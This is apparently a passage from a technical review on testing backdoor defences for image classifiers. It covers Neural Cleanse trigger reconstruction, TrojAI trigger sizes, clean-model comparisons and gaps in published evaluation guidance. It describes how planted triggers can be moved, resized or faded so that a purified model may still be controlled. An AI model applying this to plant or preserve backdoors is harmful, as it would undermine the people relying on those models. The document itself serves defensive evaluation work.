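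Both the average and the worst-case attack success rates are worth reporting. Suppose 81 of the 8,100 combinations succeed every time and the rest succeed 1% of the time. The average is just under 2%, which looks safe, but an attacker who knows one of the 81 can control the model. The average over likely positions and sizes is more relevant to accidental changes, such as those from a camera, and the worst case to an attacker who can choose the variant.

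### Reconstructed triggers as a source of variants

Trigger reconstruction can suggest variants that nobody would think of in advance. Neural Cleanse, the basis of many later methods, uses the stamping formula with an unknown opacity m for each pixel and an unknown pattern p. It searches for the m and p that minimise

error in producing the chosen class + λ · sum of m

The first term favours patterns that work, the second favours small or faint ones, and λ sets the balance between them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that the defender repeats the search for every class. A class that needs an exceptionally small pattern is a likely target of a backdoor. The method therefore already compares each target class with the others, but it assumes that the original trigger covers a small area.

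A search for a model's trigger usually finds an optimised variant, not an exact copy of the original. Tao, Shen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 network to find a natural trigger that would make it classify planes as dogs. The resulting pattern changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them only slightly, and succeeded 66% of the time. On the same task, their own method found a pattern that changed 39 pixels and succeeded 83% of the time. The size of the smallest known trigger can thus depend heavily on the search method, so comparisons between models should use the same method.

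Tao and colleagues also found that patterns from Neural Cleanse often stop working when the image is transformed. A faint pattern over most of an image may therefore reveal little about how the model responds to a small patch that an attacker moves or a camera photographs, so the test should also include plain variants.

The assumption that planted triggers are smaller than natural ones can also fail. In the second round of TrojAI, the planted polygon triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. A detector must search for large patterns to find the largest of these, but large natural triggers are easy to find in clean models. When Liu and colleagues raised one detector's trigger size limit from 400 to 3,200 pixels, it falsely flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models. Without a comparison with clean models, a search for larger triggers would make most models look suspicious.

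Reconstructing triggers before purification can still give the defender useful tests. A pattern found on the backdoored model already works on that model, so its failure after purification is informative. But many purifiers train the model to ignore reconstructed patterns, and testing with those patterns then shows only whether that training worked. The tester should leave some patterns out of the training or run a new search afterwards, again with clean models for comparison.

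People can sometimes judge reconstructed patterns well. In a user study by Sun and colleagues, participants who made triggers with the full method correctly distinguished poisoned from clean classifiers 89% of the time. Those who saw only maps of the pixels that most influenced the output on clean images were right 52% of the time, close to chance. The groups were small, and the classifiers came from the simplest TrojAI dataset.

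### What published evaluation guidance covers

Existing guidance covers most of these controls but offers little on plain trigger variants. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and made 11 recommendations. They advise researchers to run each defence on models without a backdoor, repeat the experiments and report how much the results vary. They also recommend testing against both simple attacks and adaptive attackers, who know about the defence and try to get around it. Only about 58% of the defences they reviewed had been tested against an adaptive attacker.

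None of the 11 recommendations covers moving, resizing or fading a trigger after training. An adaptive attacker might do any of these, but a researcher could also follow the advice by designing a new attack and using the same trigger in training and testing. The recommendation to include simple attacks is also relevant, since Abad and colleagues found that the BadNets attack still succeeded 94% of the time on CIFAR-100 after one defence. A purifier that stops sophisticated optimised variants may therefore not stop a moved patch.

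Large benchmarks mainly test purifiers against different backdoors by varying factors such as the attack, dataset or poisoning ratio. This is different from changing the trigger on a model that has already been purified. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 purifiers in 122,236 experiments, with eight attacks, three datasets, four network architectures and three poisoning ratios. Most of the newer purifiers were not much better or more consistent overall than two early ones.

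Existing definitions already allow for such tests. Abbasi and colleagues describe a trigger by a set of parameters τ, which can include its location, content and blending strength, and define the attack success rate for a given τ. A researcher could train with one value of τ and report the success rate for several others after purification. Abad and colleagues advise running the defence on clean models. Doing so would also provide the models needed for comparison, so the main extra work would be stamping and classifying more test images.
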